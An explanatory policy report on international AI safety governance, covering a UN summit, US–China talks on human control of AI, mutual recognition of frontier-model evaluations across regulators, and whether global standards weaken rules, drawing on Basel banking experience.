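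A UN special summit on AI safety met in Barbados on 23 November. Finland's government described the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more widely shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The UN secretary-general then asked countries to put safeguards in place within a year, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) had set an earlier deadline, now about to pass, for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross.

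The talks between the United States and China matter most because the two countries are home to nearly all the leading developers. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

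The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Both governments had put something similar in writing in November 2024, when their published summaries of a meeting between Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

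Carney met Xi in Shenzhen the same week. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian summary records an agreement to strengthen cooperation, but no mechanism or timetable.

None of these statements gives developers a new duty. The incident channel could have a practical effect soonest, since it needs only two willing governments. Governments can share only what they know, so a national law requiring developers to report incidents would give them more to share.

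### Could one evaluation serve several authorities?

Under mutual recognition, one country's authority accepts tests or inspections carried out by another country's authority or by an approved body there. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to do this for inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not recognise every EU country's inspectorate until 2019, after assessing each one. Both sides already regulated medicines strictly, so most of the work was establishing whether they could trust each other's inspectors.

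A single report on a frontier AI model could already help satisfy several rules. For example, outside evaluators might test an unreleased model's ability to carry out a cyberattack and also try to get past its safeguards.

| Rule | What the report could supply | What would still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | The outside evaluation for one of the four compulsory risks | Evaluations of the other risks and the developer's case for release |
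| State transparency reports | Results to summarise, and an account of the outsiders' part | The developer's assessment of other catastrophic risks |
| Illinois audit | Evidence that the developer ran a test its framework promised | A judgement on whether the developer followed its framework and the law |
| White House accord | Evidence on whether the safeguards work | An assessment of the company's other internal controls |

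A developer would therefore need at least two documents, an evaluation of the model and an audit of the company. One audit might satisfy both Illinois and the accord, since both call for an outsider to check the company's practices.

All the authorities would need results for the model the developer releases, with its safeguards both on and off. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how misleading a report on the wrong variant could be. The evaluators would also have to meet the strictest independence rules, which are probably the EU code's for now, and the developer would have to let them send the same unredacted evidence to every authority.

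Authorities would find it easier to recognise each other's measurements than each other's conclusions. California and the EU define the risks differently, so both could accept that a model broke into a network in 8 of 10 attempts and still disagree about whether the developer had done enough.

So far, the work has mainly consisted of comparing the texts of different frameworks. NIST published tables that match its risk framework to Singapore's testing framework in 2023 and to Japan's business guidelines in 2024. These tables help companies find overlapping requirements, but they don't oblige anyone to accept a test result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents go further, but a company's interpretation of the law doesn't bind a regulator. The state laws' equivalence clauses apply only to federal standards, so an evaluation accepted by EU regulators has no special status in California.

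The network of institutes could reduce the duplication before any government signs a recognition agreement. If its members adopted one procedure for cyber tests and one format for results, each authority could use the same evidence under its own law. The joint exercises are a sensible start, because they show which differences in method matter.

### Do international standards settle at the weakest level?

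When every member must consent, the least willing one can block a strict rule or weaken it. Companies can then cite the agreed standard as a reason not to do more. Developers might even persuade legislators to replace the EU's code with a weak global standard for AI.

Experience in banking partly supports this worry. The Basel Committee revised its capital rules in 2017, but American regulators were still issuing new proposals in March 2026, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026). By December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, Britain postponed its version by a year because it didn't know what the United States would do, and the European Commission consulted on temporarily relaxing some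 rules where other countries had departed from them.

Defenders of international standards reply that a minimum leaves countries free to do more. The American liquidity rule, for example, took full effect earlier than Basel required and was stricter in places. For frontier AI, the alternative to a weak minimum in most countries is no binding rule. The peer reviews also led countries to correct many national rules that fell short.

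Both sides are right about different rules. Countries exceeded the liquidity standard when the crisis was recent and their banks could afford it, but they waited for one another on capital rules that banks strongly opposed. A power to delay frontier models would resemble the capital rules, because each country would worry about holding back its own developers while a rival's continued. Rules on test methods and incident reports would be much less of a burden, so they are better candidates for a first agreement.

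A smaller group of countries could set a higher standard and apply it to anyone who sells to them, as the EU already does alone. But such a group has less influence over a model that a developer uses only internally. Preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face would depend mainly on the country where the developer trains and tests its models, which for the most capable models is usually the United States.
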